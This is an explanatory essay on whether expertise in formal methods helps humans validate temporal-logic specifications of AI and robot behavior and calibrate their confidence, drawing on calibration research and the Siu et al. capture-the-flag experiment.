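# Whether expertise in formal methods improves calibration when humans validate AI behavior

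## What validating a formal specification involves, and how calibration is measured

Formal methods are mathematical languages and tools for stating what a system does and proving that it does so. Their central object is the formal specification, which states in logic which behaviors a system may or must show. A specification for a delivery robot might require that it never enter a stairwell and that it reach the loading dock within ten minutes. Because these requirements are written in logic, a computer can check a design against them without anyone having to interpret ordinary English.

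Researchers now apply these languages to AI systems, mostly to robots and other autonomous agents. Some write a specification and have an algorithm plan behavior that satisfies it. Others use algorithms to infer a specification from examples of behavior, and offer the resulting formula as a description that a person can read and approve. A person must then decide whether a system that obeys the formula will behave acceptably.

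People with training in logic seem well suited to validating formal specifications, and their training might help in two ways. They might be right more often than other people, and they might have a better sense of when they are right, so that their stated confidence helps others decide when to trust their answers. A person can have either ability without the other.

### Verification and validation

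Verification checks that a system satisfies its specification, while validation checks that the specification, or the behavior it permits, is what people want. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) take this distinction from the IEEE software engineering standard, under which validation determines whether a product "solves the right problems". They add that usage varies between fields, and that some writers doubt whether the two are separate activities.

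A proof, the strongest form of verification, establishes that every behavior of a mathematical model of the system satisfies a formal specification. It does not establish that the specification matches what the system's owners wanted, because their intention is not a mathematical object. An engineer can write that intention as a second formula and try to prove that the specification implies it. This often catches mistakes, but the second formula then needs the same scrutiny. Eventually a person has to compare a formula with an intention that nobody has formalized, and no software will detect an error in that comparison. A tool that receives a misunderstood property "will blindly apply this property" (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), whether or not the property's author wanted the resulting behavior.

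The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Hurley and colleagues quote, holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in implementing them. That is a sweeping claim, and "requirements" covers much more than logical formulas. But even a much weaker version would mean that a flawless proof leaves a large share of the risk in place.

### Reading temporal logic

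Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about sequences of states. Each sequence, such as one path a robot could take, is called a trace. Greenman and colleagues explain LTL's handful of operators in English as follows: G(x) means that x always holds, F(x) that x holds at least once, X(x) that x holds in the next state, and "x U y" that y eventually holds and x holds until then. Operators can be combined, so "not F(not x)" means that x never fails, which is equivalent to G(x). Plain LTL has no deadlines, so a robot satisfies F(goal) no matter how long it takes to reach the goal.

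Signal temporal logic (STL) is related to LTL but handles numerical quantities and explicit time intervals. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold ("speed is below 2"), and each operator has an interval, written [a,b]. At time t, G[a,b] is true if the statement holds at every moment from t + a to t + b, and F[a,b] is true if it holds at one or more of those moments. Each interval is measured from the moment its operator is evaluated, which matters when operators are nested. For example, F[0,5] G[0,3] "the door is closed" means that at some point in the next five steps, the door is closed and stays closed for three more steps.

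Formulas from actual research are harder to read. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) presents one as a simple case, taken from work on learning specifications from data. Its first part requires a quantity z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. The second requires a velocity of at least 3.31 from time 473 to 490, and the third requires a quantity y to drop below 10.54 at some moment between 473 and 491. The formula is true if the first two parts hold, or if the first fails and the third holds.

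### A specification that permits a losing path

Siu et al. and Hurley et al. both test human validators with grid games in which a robot has to reach an objective while keeping away from opponents. A small example of this kind shows what validation requires.

Suppose a robot starts at (1,1) on a five-by-five grid, with each square written as (column, row). Its goal is (5,5), and an opponent stands still at (3,3). At each step the robot moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It wins if it reaches the goal by step 12 without coming within one square of the opponent, diagonals included. It therefore loses if it enters any of the nine squares in the middle, while the sixteen around the edge are safe.

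Let d be the robot's distance from the opponent, counted as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, and let g be its distance from the goal. An engineer writes this specification, in which the subscripts mark the first and last step of each interval and ∧ means "and":

G₀₋₆(d > 1) ∧ F₀₋₁₂(g < 1)

The specification requires the robot to stay more than one square from the opponent at every step from 0 to 6, and to be at the goal at some step up to 12. The quickest route to the goal takes eight moves. The engineer ended the first interval at step 6 because a robot that has followed a quickest route and stayed clear of the opponent through that step is on the outer edge, two squares from the goal, with no danger left ahead of it.

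A reviewer might test the formula by imagining the robot running along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side. Both rules hold and the robot wins at step 8. The mirror-image route, up the left side and along the top, wins too. But the formula doesn't require the robot to hurry. Suppose it waits on its starting square for four steps and then moves right twice, so that at step 6 it stands at (3,1), two squares from the opponent. The first rule has now expired. At step 7 the robot moves up to (3,2), right beside the opponent, and loses the game. If it then continues through (4,2) and (5,2) and up the edge, it reaches (5,5) at exactly step 12, so this losing path meets every rule on the list.

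Siu and colleagues count a specification as valid only if every plan that satisfies it wins, so one losing plan that satisfies it proves it invalid. A winning plan rules out only one possible counterexample, and with up to five choices at each of twelve steps, there are up to 244 million sequences of moves. Establishing validity therefore takes an argument that covers all satisfying plans at once, rather than a trial of some of them. If the engineer extends the first interval to step 12, this argument is short, because any plan that satisfies the new formula keeps clear for the whole game and reaches the goal in time, which is the definition of winning.

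A specification can also fail because no plan can satisfy it. This would have happened if the engineer had shortened the second interval to seven steps, since the goal is eight moves away. Participants in the experiment by Siu and colleagues therefore choose among three answers: valid, invalid because no plan can meet the specification, and invalid because some permitted plan loses. They have to consider both safety (the robot never meets the opponent) and liveness (the robot eventually reaches its goal).

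Hurley and colleagues required two of their three groups to draw paths before answering, three winning ones for "valid" or one losing one for "invalid". The requirement was uneven because a single losing path proves a specification invalid, while three winning paths are only exploration. Siu and colleagues suspect that some people stop checking once they find one winning plan.

In the game, a computer could find the losing path instantly, because the winning condition is easy to formalize, and once it is formalized, validation becomes verification. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge this, but they have people do the validation because winning stands in for intentions that are much harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". Unlike the experimenters, people who validate real systems have no known correct answer to check against. Everyone who relies on their verdict therefore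 also relies on their sense of how good the verdict is.

### Accuracy, confidence, calibration and resolution

Accuracy is the share of a person's judgments that are correct. Confidence is how certain the person says they are that a given judgment is correct, ideally expressed as a probability. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, notes that when there are k answers to choose from, confidence in the chosen one should be at least 1/k. With three answers the minimum is 33%, because anyone less confident than that should choose a different answer.

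Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. People are well calibrated if, in the long run, 80% of the judgments they make with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. A single error at 70% confidence doesn't show that someone is poorly calibrated. But if someone assigns 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, then, as Lichtenstein and colleagues write, "there is something wrong with these assessments".

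Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive. It is a coarser measure than calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a reviewer might be 90% confident on ten specifications and get five right, then 50% confident on ten more and get nine right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so overconfidence is zero. The reviewer is still poorly calibrated, because their confidence was 40 percentage points too high on the first ten and 40 points too low on the rest.

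Resolution, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgments from their wrong ones. A person can have good calibration and poor resolution, or the reverse. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who expects to get 75% of a memory test right and does, but has no idea which answers are wrong. It also describes someone who states 100% confidence in every correct answer and 60% in every wrong one. This person's confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, but it is poorly calibrated because none of the answers given 60% are correct.

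### The Brier score and three reviewers

The Brier score reflects both properties in a single number. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score for weather forecasters at the US Weather Bureau. The original version adds up the squared gaps for every category, including both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and, with two categories, is twice the figures below.

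Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than their real beliefs, and a line of algebra shows that this one does not. Suppose that a person states confidence p on a batch of judgments, of which a share q is correct. The average score on the batch is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the expected score. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he hopes to beat the system by forecasting only zeros and ones.

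The same identity leads to the split of the score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Sort all the judgments by stated confidence. Let wₖ be the share of judgments at level pₖ, let qₖ be the accuracy at that level, and let c be accuracy overall. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation in a few steps: average the identity over all levels, then use the fact that the leftover terms qₖ(1 − qₖ) average to c(1 − c) minus the spread of the qₖ around c. The result is

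Brier score = c(1 − c) − Σ wₖ(qₖ − c)² + Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)²,

or uncertainty minus resolution plus calibration error. (Meteorologists call the last term "reliability".) Uncertainty is the score of a person who has accuracy c and states exactly c every time. Resolution lowers the score when accuracy differs from one confidence level to another. Someone who always states the same confidence has zero resolution, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out, and forecasts are useful in its sense only when resolution exceeds calibration error. Machine-learning researchers use the same split to grade a classifier's confidence in its top answer, for instance in *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019).

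Now let three reviewers each judge 20 specifications, with three possible answers per specification.

| Reviewer | Correct | Stated confidence | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 60% every time | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 14 of 20 | 95% every time | 0.21 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2725 |
| C | 12 of 20 | 80% on ten (8 correct), 40% on ten (4 correct) | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |

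B is the most accurate of the three but has the worst score. Each of B's fourteen correct answers adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, but each of the six errors adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The total is 5.45, which divided by 20 gives 0.2725. A is perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence doesn't help find the mistakes. C gets as many answers right as A, and a manager can use C's confidence to decide which answers to check.

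Suppose the manager has time to recheck ten of the twenty judgments and the recheck catches every error in them. C's ten judgments at 40% contain six of C's eight errors, so rechecking those leaves two. B's confidence doesn't help the manager choose which judgments to recheck, and rechecking ten at random leaves an average of three of B's six errors. Rechecking ten of A's at random leaves an average of four. Resolution is useful only if someone acts on it, so if there is no time for rechecking, B is the best reviewer, with six errors to A's and C's eight each.

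The manager can partly correct for B's overconfidence. Anyone who knows B's record can read "95%" as "70%", and Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the calibration error equals the improvement from this kind of substitution. The change would lower B's Brier score to 0.21, still slightly worse than C's. No relabeling can give B resolution, because B reports the same confidence every time.

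The score can favor a less accurate reviewer because its uncertainty term is largest at 50% accuracy and falls on either side. A reviewer who is right 35% of the time and reports 35% confidence scores 0.2275, better than A. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this term could be read as a measure of knowledge in a task with two alternatives, but with three, accuracy can drop below one half and that reading no longer holds. A study therefore has to report accuracy alongside the score. The resolution term also doesn't show whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. The reviewer with five right at 90% confidence and nine right at 50% has a resolution of 0.04, the same as C, despite being less accurate when more confident. Only the calibration error of 0.16 reflects this problem.

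Small samples also make calibration hard to measure. With 20 judgments, an observed accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, and even a perfectly calibrated person will show some calibration error by chance. Researchers therefore pool many people's answers, but Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that pooling can hide differences between individuals. They add that a test with only a few items may by chance contain mostly deceptive ones, which would make everyone look overconfident.

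Comparing experts with novices is also difficult because resolution depends partly on accuracy. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the limiting case of a person who guesses at random. This person's correct answers are luck, so even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't help them distinguish those answers from the wrong ones. Low resolution in a group that performs near chance may therefore be weak evidence that its members lack self-knowledge.

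### What a five-point scale can and cannot show

Many experiments do not ask for probabilities. For instance, Siu and colleagues had participants rate their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". Such ratings are enough to show resolution, which requires only that confidence levels can be ordered. Higham and Higham (2018) explain in *New improved gamma* that, on a scale from 1 to 6, resolution is good if correct answers get higher ratings on average than wrong ones, and perfect if every correct answer gets a 6 and every wrong one a 1.

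One standard measure, which Fleming and Lau recommend over simple correlations, treats each point on the scale in turn as the border between "high" and "low" confidence. At each border, it calculates the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers rated high. The area under the curve plotted from these shares is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The area is 0.71 for C and 0.5 for A and B, where 0.5 means that the ratings do not separate correct answers from wrong ones. The measure uses only the order of the ratings, so it would be the same if C had said "fairly confident" and "unsure" instead of 80% and 40%.

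Ratings on a scale don't show the size of overconfidence, which is the difference between a stated probability and the proportion of correct answers, because a rating of 5 is not a probability. Suppose B had answered "very confident" twenty times and been right 14 times. B is overconfident by 25 points if "very confident" means 95%, but perfectly calibrated if it means "about 70%, which is as sure as I ever get with these formulas", and the data are the same either way. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* quotes an early experimenter's remark that people "place very different meanings on the degree of confidence", with some nearly always confident and others seldom. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* likewise treats a person's average rating as under strategic control, because people can choose to favor the low or the high end of the scale.

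A five-point scale does allow a relative comparison. If two groups are equally accurate and use the words in the same way, the group that gives higher ratings is more confident. But experts and novices may well use the words differently. A logician might say "very confident" to mean that they are sure they read the symbols correctly, while a novice might be describing a general feeling about the answer.

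## Theories of how expertise affects confidence

People who study temporal logic get better at working out what formulas mean, and they also start to see themselves as people who understand formulas. Psychologists have studied the opposing effects of these two changes. Knowledge may help experts notice mistakes, but feeling knowledgeable may make them more confident in all their answers, including the wrong ones.

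### Noticing one's own mistakes

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) makes the best-known case that expertise improves self-knowledge. It argues that the skills a person needs to produce a right answer are often the same skills they need to recognize one. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar, for example, will make grammatical mistakes without noticing them. The least skilled people should therefore overestimate themselves the most.

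In a 1999 study by Kruger and Dunning, 45 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question test of logical reasoning and guessed how they had ranked. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but guessed the 62nd. The top quarter scored at the 86th and guessed the 68th.

In 2002 the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected that two ordinary facts can produce much of this pattern. First, people's guesses about their rank are only loosely related to their actual rank, so those at either extreme tend to guess too close to the middle (regression to the mean). Second, most people believe they are somewhat better than average. Suppose every student who took the logic test had ignored their own performance and guessed the 61st percentile, the average guess. The bottom quarter would have guessed 49 points too high and the top quarter 25 points too low. The actual errors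 were 50 and 18 points. Kruger and Dunning are right that regression alone would make the errors at the two ends about equal, but a general belief in being above average is enough to make them unequal.

The students also guessed how many questions they had answered correctly, and these guesses fit the theory less well. The bottom quarter guessed 14.2 on average and the top quarter 14.0, but their actual averages were 9.6 and 16.9. If skill in logic had helped these students monitor their own reasoning, the two groups should have given different numbers.

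Kruger and Dunning's better evidence comes from an experiment that changed people's skill. They gave 140 students ten versions of a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. A typical version shows four cards, A, 7, B and 4, and asks which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, because a vowel on the back of the 4 would break the rule. Half the students then had a ten-minute lesson in solving such problems, after which all the students marked each of their own answers right or wrong. Among students in the bottom quarter, those who had taken the lesson marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, against 3.5 for those who had not. These trained students also lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0. Regression to the mean can't explain this change, because the test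 scores were already fixed when the lesson began.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's, though. The bottom quarter of students had averaged 0.3 correct answers out of ten, so marking every answer as wrong would have been accurate for about 9.7 of them. The result is therefore weak evidence about resolution, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. The lesson also taught the method for the same problems that the students then marked, and they didn't attempt any new ones. This shows that training can expose earlier mistakes, but someone validating a specification needs to doubt a mistake they are making while already using all their training.

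Another of Kruger and Dunning's studies is closer to validation because participants judged other people's work. Students from the top and bottom quarters of a grammar test each graded five classmates' papers. The grades the top students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. Skill improved the accuracy of the grading, but they did not ask how confident the graders were in each mark.

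Much of the dispute is about how people rank themselves against others, which differs from how confident they are in a particular answer. The two measures can give different results even for the same experts. According to the review *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), experts tend to rank themselves too low, but studies that use economic models find them overconfident.

Kruger and Dunning also argued that people need some minimal knowledge of a task before they overestimate their ability at it. People who have no idea how to begin a task, such as translating Slovenian proverbs, know that they can't do it. By the same reasoning, someone who can't read temporal logic at all should be suitably unsure about a formula, while someone who has just learned the operators is at risk of overconfidence.

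### The hard-easy effect

Overconfidence is common among people of all kinds and depends heavily on task difficulty. Experiments typically use general-knowledge questions. Summarizing the early results, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that answers given with 70% confidence were right about 60% of the time, and those given with 90% confidence about 75%. When people were absolutely certain, they were still wrong about one time in five. In the eight experiments reported in *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978), participants were almost uniformly overconfident, even after being told that the tasks were hard.

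In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* (1977), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that calibration improved with knowledge, but only up to a point. The people who performed worst were the most overconfident, and training people in an unfamiliar task improved both their accuracy and their calibration. Calibration was best when people answered about 80% of the questions correctly, and on very easy questions they became underconfident. Overall, people seemed rather insensitive to how much they knew.

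This pattern is called the hard-easy effect: overconfidence grows as questions get harder, whoever is answering. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose that everyone's average confidence, in percent, equals 40 plus half their accuracy. This rule is invented, but it has the right shape:

| Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | +15 |
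| 60% | 70% | +10 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 85% | −5 |

Suppose an expert and a novice set their confidence by the same rule when judging the same specifications. If the expert gets 80% right and the novice 60%, the expert is perfectly calibrated on average and the novice is overconfident by ten points. This makes the expert appear to have better self-knowledge, but on harder specifications, where the expert also gets 60% right, the expert is overconfident by ten points too.

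Part of the effect comes from the limits of the confidence scale rather than from psychology. Someone who guesses among three answers is right about 33% of the time, which is also the lowest confidence that makes sense, so any error in their confidence must be overconfidence. Someone who is always right can only be underconfident.

The hard-easy effect makes a simple comparison of experts and novices hard to interpret. A fairer comparison would give experts harder specifications, so that both groups are equally accurate, and then test whether the experts are still better calibrated. The researchers would have to measure difficulty beforehand, with other people. If they chose specifications on which these same experts had done badly, some of the bad results would be due to chance, and the experts would look overconfident even if they were well calibrated.

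### Feeling like an expert

Feeling like an expert can lead people to claim knowledge of things that don't exist. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) call this overclaiming in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*. In one test, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their familiarity with 15 financial terms, three of which were made up, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit" (Association for Psychological Science, *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*). The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiar they said the made-up terms were, regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning people that some items on a list were made up didn't remove the effect.

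The researchers also manipulated how knowledgeable people felt. They randomly assigned people to an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of geography higher than the other groups did, though the quiz had barely changed what they knew. They were also more likely to say they recognized places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

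Real expertise has the opposite effect. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) combined 17 studies by the same researchers and found that the more people knew about a topic, the less they overclaimed. The protection was modest, and it was greatest among people who considered themselves experts. The paper also found that experts in medicine and developmental psychology overclaimed less than novices. A course in logic presumably raises both students' knowledge and their opinion of it, so its net effect on overclaiming depends on how much it raises each.

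Overclaiming is an error about vocabulary, and applying it to formulas takes an extra step. A logician can read the engineer's specification for the grid game in a few seconds. That reading is correct and feels complete, but it leaves out the losing path. The logician could easily mistake understanding what the formula means for understanding what it permits. A novice who has to work through the symbols one at a time doesn't get that feeling of completeness.

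Some indirect evidence supports this idea. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, notes that confidence often depends on how consistent a person's information is, not on how good it is. A well-written formula is entirely consistent, whether or not it matches what anyone wanted. The paper also describes an experiment in which statisticians, two of whom had written textbooks, chose sample sizes for realistic studies. They went wrong when they followed their intuitions, because they failed to apply rules they knew. Evidence on reading is less clear. Glenberg and Epstein found in 1987 that people who had taken more courses in a subject were worse at predicting whether they could answer questions about a text in it, but later work attributes very little of the variation in such predictions to knowledge of the subject.

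### Regular environments and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. In their view, an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". An experienced fire commander may sense that a building is about to collapse because burning buildings give signs beforehand and the commander has seen many such buildings. A stock trader's hunches deserve less trust, since any public sign that a share was underpriced would already have changed its price. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) names bridge players and weather forecasters as examples of good calibration, and both groups learn the outcomes of their judgments quickly and often.

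One person can meet these conditions in part of a job and not in the rest. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman sees fractionation as one cause of overconfidence. Professionals get ample feedback on some tasks, grow confident for good reason, and then feel the same confidence on tasks where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

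Formal methods work seems to divide this way. A prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, rejects a faulty step within seconds or minutes, and logic is a highly regular environment. Someone who spends years with such tools should develop a good sense of which statements are provable and which proofs will fail. But a prover gives no feedback on whether the specification matches what people want. The engineer may learn of a mismatch only when the system misbehaves in use, possibly years later, or may never learn of it.

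Engineers also get more feedback about specifications that are too strict than about ones that are too permissive. If the engineer in the grid game had set the impossible seven-step deadline, a planning algorithm would have reported the problem at once. With the specification that permits the losing path, the algorithm would return some plan, quite possibly a winning one, and the engineer would have no reason to look again. Similarly, when engineers check a finished design, a rule that is too strict produces an alarm, and investigating it may reveal that the rule is at fault, whereas a rule that is too permissive lets the design pass. Years of practice could therefore teach people to catch impossible and overly strict specifications while teaching them little about permissive ones. Each pass might even strengthen their trust in specifications that nobody has properly validated.

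This reading may be too pessimistic. Klein's examples of well-calibrated professionals include engineers, who usually decline to judge matters outside their competence. Formal methods experts learn early to distinguish verification from validation, so they may well be cautious about validation. Kahneman and Klein are also writing about intuition, and a validator can reason step by step instead. A validator who constructs an argument covering every permitted plan doesn't need reliable intuition. But in most cases validators have to decide when they have checked enough, and they usually base that decision on how confident they feel.

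### Predictions for validating behavior

Suppose that experts in logic and people with only a short introduction to it judge the same specifications and state a probability for each answer. The accounts above lead to different expectations about the experts:

| Account | Accuracy | Average confidence | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge exposes errors | Higher than novices' | Closer to accuracy | Higher than novices' |
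| Hard-easy effect | Higher, if training makes the task easier | Higher, but by less than accuracy | No prediction |
| Feeling of expertise | Little change | Higher than novices' | The same or lower |
| Feedback conditions | Higher for impossible specifications, little change for permissive ones | Higher for both | Good only where tools have given feedback |

Average confidence is a poor test of these theories because nearly all of them are compatible with experts being both more accurate and more confident. Experts' confidence when they are wrong is more informative. If knowledge helps people notice their errors, an expert who misjudges a formula should be less sure of the answer than a novice who misjudges the same one. If a feeling of expertise drives confidence, the expert should be more sure. The comparison has to use the same formulas for both groups, because experts will get the easy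 ones right and their remaining errors will be on harder material.

Matching the groups on accuracy, as described above, tests whether the hard-easy effect fully explains the experts' better calibration. If it does, their advantage will disappear when their specifications are as hard for them as the novices' are for the novices. Kruger and Dunning's argument suggests that some advantage would remain, at least for slips in logic, because experts still know more of what is needed to notice them.

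The experts may also be no more accurate than the novices. Kruger and Dunning's theory would then give no reason to expect better calibration from them, because it holds that people judge their own answers with the same skill they use to find correct ones. Any extra confidence among the experts would be overconfidence.

The feedback account implies that experts will be most overconfident about specifications that some winning plans and some losing plans satisfy. Automated tools are also least likely to flag these specifications, so experts' misplaced confidence in them would be the hardest to detect. Researchers can test the account only if they report results separately for each type of specification.

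## A controlled experiment comparing people with and without formal methods training

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested these predictions fairly directly. They asked 62 people, 13 of whom knew formal methods well, to validate specifications for a robot game and rate their confidence in each answer. People more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, and the 13 experts were very confident whether or not their answers were right. The accuracy result is reasonably well supported. The evidence that experts' confidence predicts their accuracy less well than other people's does is much weaker, mainly because there were so few experts.

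### An assumption that researchers had not tested

Siu and colleagues first searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Each paper earned one point if it cited social science research in support of its approach, and a second if it built the cited method into its algorithm. Three papers earned one point and none earned two. The researchers also found that, for all 25 papers, nobody other than the authors had tried to interpret the specifications produced.

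In these papers, "interpretable" mostly seems to mean that the numbers in a formula stand for something, such as a speed or a distance, and that the formula isn't too long. Such formulas do differ from neural networks, where most of the numbers have no such meaning, but this difference doesn't show how well people read either one. Ho Chit Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being interpretable to humans.

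Tests with humans are also rare outside temporal logic. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched for all research on explainable AI and confirmed human tests in only 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Siu also co-wrote this survey. The figure is probably too low, because the team read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and "user study" was not among their search terms. The team responds that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

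In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used a query tool built on a version of LTL, and most understood the queries well. They matched a query with one of four descriptions of behavior, or the reverse, so the study tested whether they could read queries rather than validate behavior.

### The capture-the-flag task

Siu and colleagues recruited some participants from a pool of volunteers from the general public. To find experts, they emailed formal methods research groups other than their own. All participants rated their familiarity with formal methods on a five-point scale and explained their ratings. Some thought that knowing everyday arithmetic meant knowing formal logic, so the researchers lowered ratings that the explanations did not support, but never raised any. This made it more likely that anyone left with a 4 or 5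 was an expert, though a few experts who underrated themselves may have ended up in the other group.

Participants then learned the rules of the game, the STL notation and how to read a decision tree, with practice questions and feedback. In the game, a blue team has to reach a flag and carry it home without meeting a red opponent. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification. Some cases had no opponents, and in the others the opponents never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They chose one of the three answers described earlier (valid, impossible to satisfy, or open to a losing plan) and then rated their confidence.

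The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, an English version with each condition on its own line and nested parts indented, and a decision tree, which machine-learning researchers often describe as easy to interpret. All were short, with between 17 and 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. Siu told MIT News that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

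Participants earned $5 for finishing and about 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the most correct answers. This gave them a financial reason to answer correctly, but their pay didn't depend on their confidence ratings, so they lost nothing by inflating them. A scoring rule like Brier's would have penalized inflated ratings.

### Accuracy compared with simple strategies

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would score 10 on average, so participants did learn something from the specifications. But half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score 15 on average.

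Participants could not have planned to do this, because they had no way of knowing how many specifications were valid. The comparison still shows that a score of 45% is of little use to anyone relying on the answers. Accuracy also has a weakness as a measure, because a reviewer who always answers "valid" would score higher than the average participant while approving every specification that lets the robot lose.

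Individual scores varied widely. If everyone had the same 45% chance of being right on each case, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.7 correct answers. The actual standard deviation was 6.1, so some people were much better at the task than others.

The presentation format had no significant effect on accuracy. If the formats were equally common, each accounted for about 620 answers, which would usually be enough to detect a difference of eight percentage points. A large benefit from plain English is therefore unlikely. Since the English version spelled out every symbol, unfamiliar notation can't have been the main obstacle. Participants still tended to say afterwards that they preferred the English version, so their preferences were not a good guide to which format improved their accuracy.

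The length and nesting of a specification also had no significant effect on accuracy, although errors rose slightly with both. The specifications covered only a narrow range, so this result may not hold for those of real systems, which can be far longer.

### A bias toward approval

Most of the participants' mistakes were judging a specification valid when it permitted a loss. They were right more often than wrong on valid specifications (d = 0.82), but the reverse was true on specifications that permitted a loss (d = −1.12). Here d is the average difference between the number of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, and both differences are large by the usual standards. Siu and colleagues call this tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is an affirmation bias.

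Participants were right about 45% of the specifications overall. They were right about more than half of the valid ones, which made up half the total, so they must have been right about fewer than roughly 41% of the invalid ones.

The evidence of bias is that participants did worse on losing specifications than on valid ones. The poor result on losing specifications could by itself come from guessing, since a person guessing at random among three answers is wrong two times out of three on every kind of case. But a random guesser would also be wrong about most of the valid specifications, and the participants were not.

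Some errors on losing specifications were also less dangerous than they look. If a participant answered that no plan could meet a specification that permitted a loss, the researchers would have marked this wrong, but in practice the answer would have kept the specification out of use. The rate of dangerous approvals is therefore no higher than the error rate, and probably somewhat lower.

The bias has two plausible explanations. Siu and colleagues cite older psychology research which found that people take longer to process negative information than positive, and tend to avoid the effort. On this view, participants lean toward "valid" when they are unsure. Alternatively, participants may stop searching once they find one winning plan. They would then answer "valid" too often even without leaning toward it, because losing plans are harder to find than winning ones. We can't tell from the experiment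 which explanation is right, but they call for different remedies. A warning about the bias might help people who lean toward approval, while people who stop searching too early need a better way to search.

The bias doesn't seem specific to this game, since Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed Greenman and colleagues' data on LTL.

It is less clear whether experts are prone to it. The researchers compared how often experts and other participants gave each of the three answers and found no significant differences. The closest to significance was "no plan can meet the specification", with a p-value of 0.025 against a threshold of 0.017, which they had lowered because they made three comparisons. With only 13 experts, the test could easily miss a sizable difference. The researchers also counted answers whether or not they were correct, so this comparison can't test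 the feedback account from the previous section.

### How much familiarity helped

People who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher. The correlation between recoded familiarity and score was 0.279 (p = 0.019). Familiarity also predicted correct answers in a regression that controlled for age, education, format, complexity and validity (p < 0.001).

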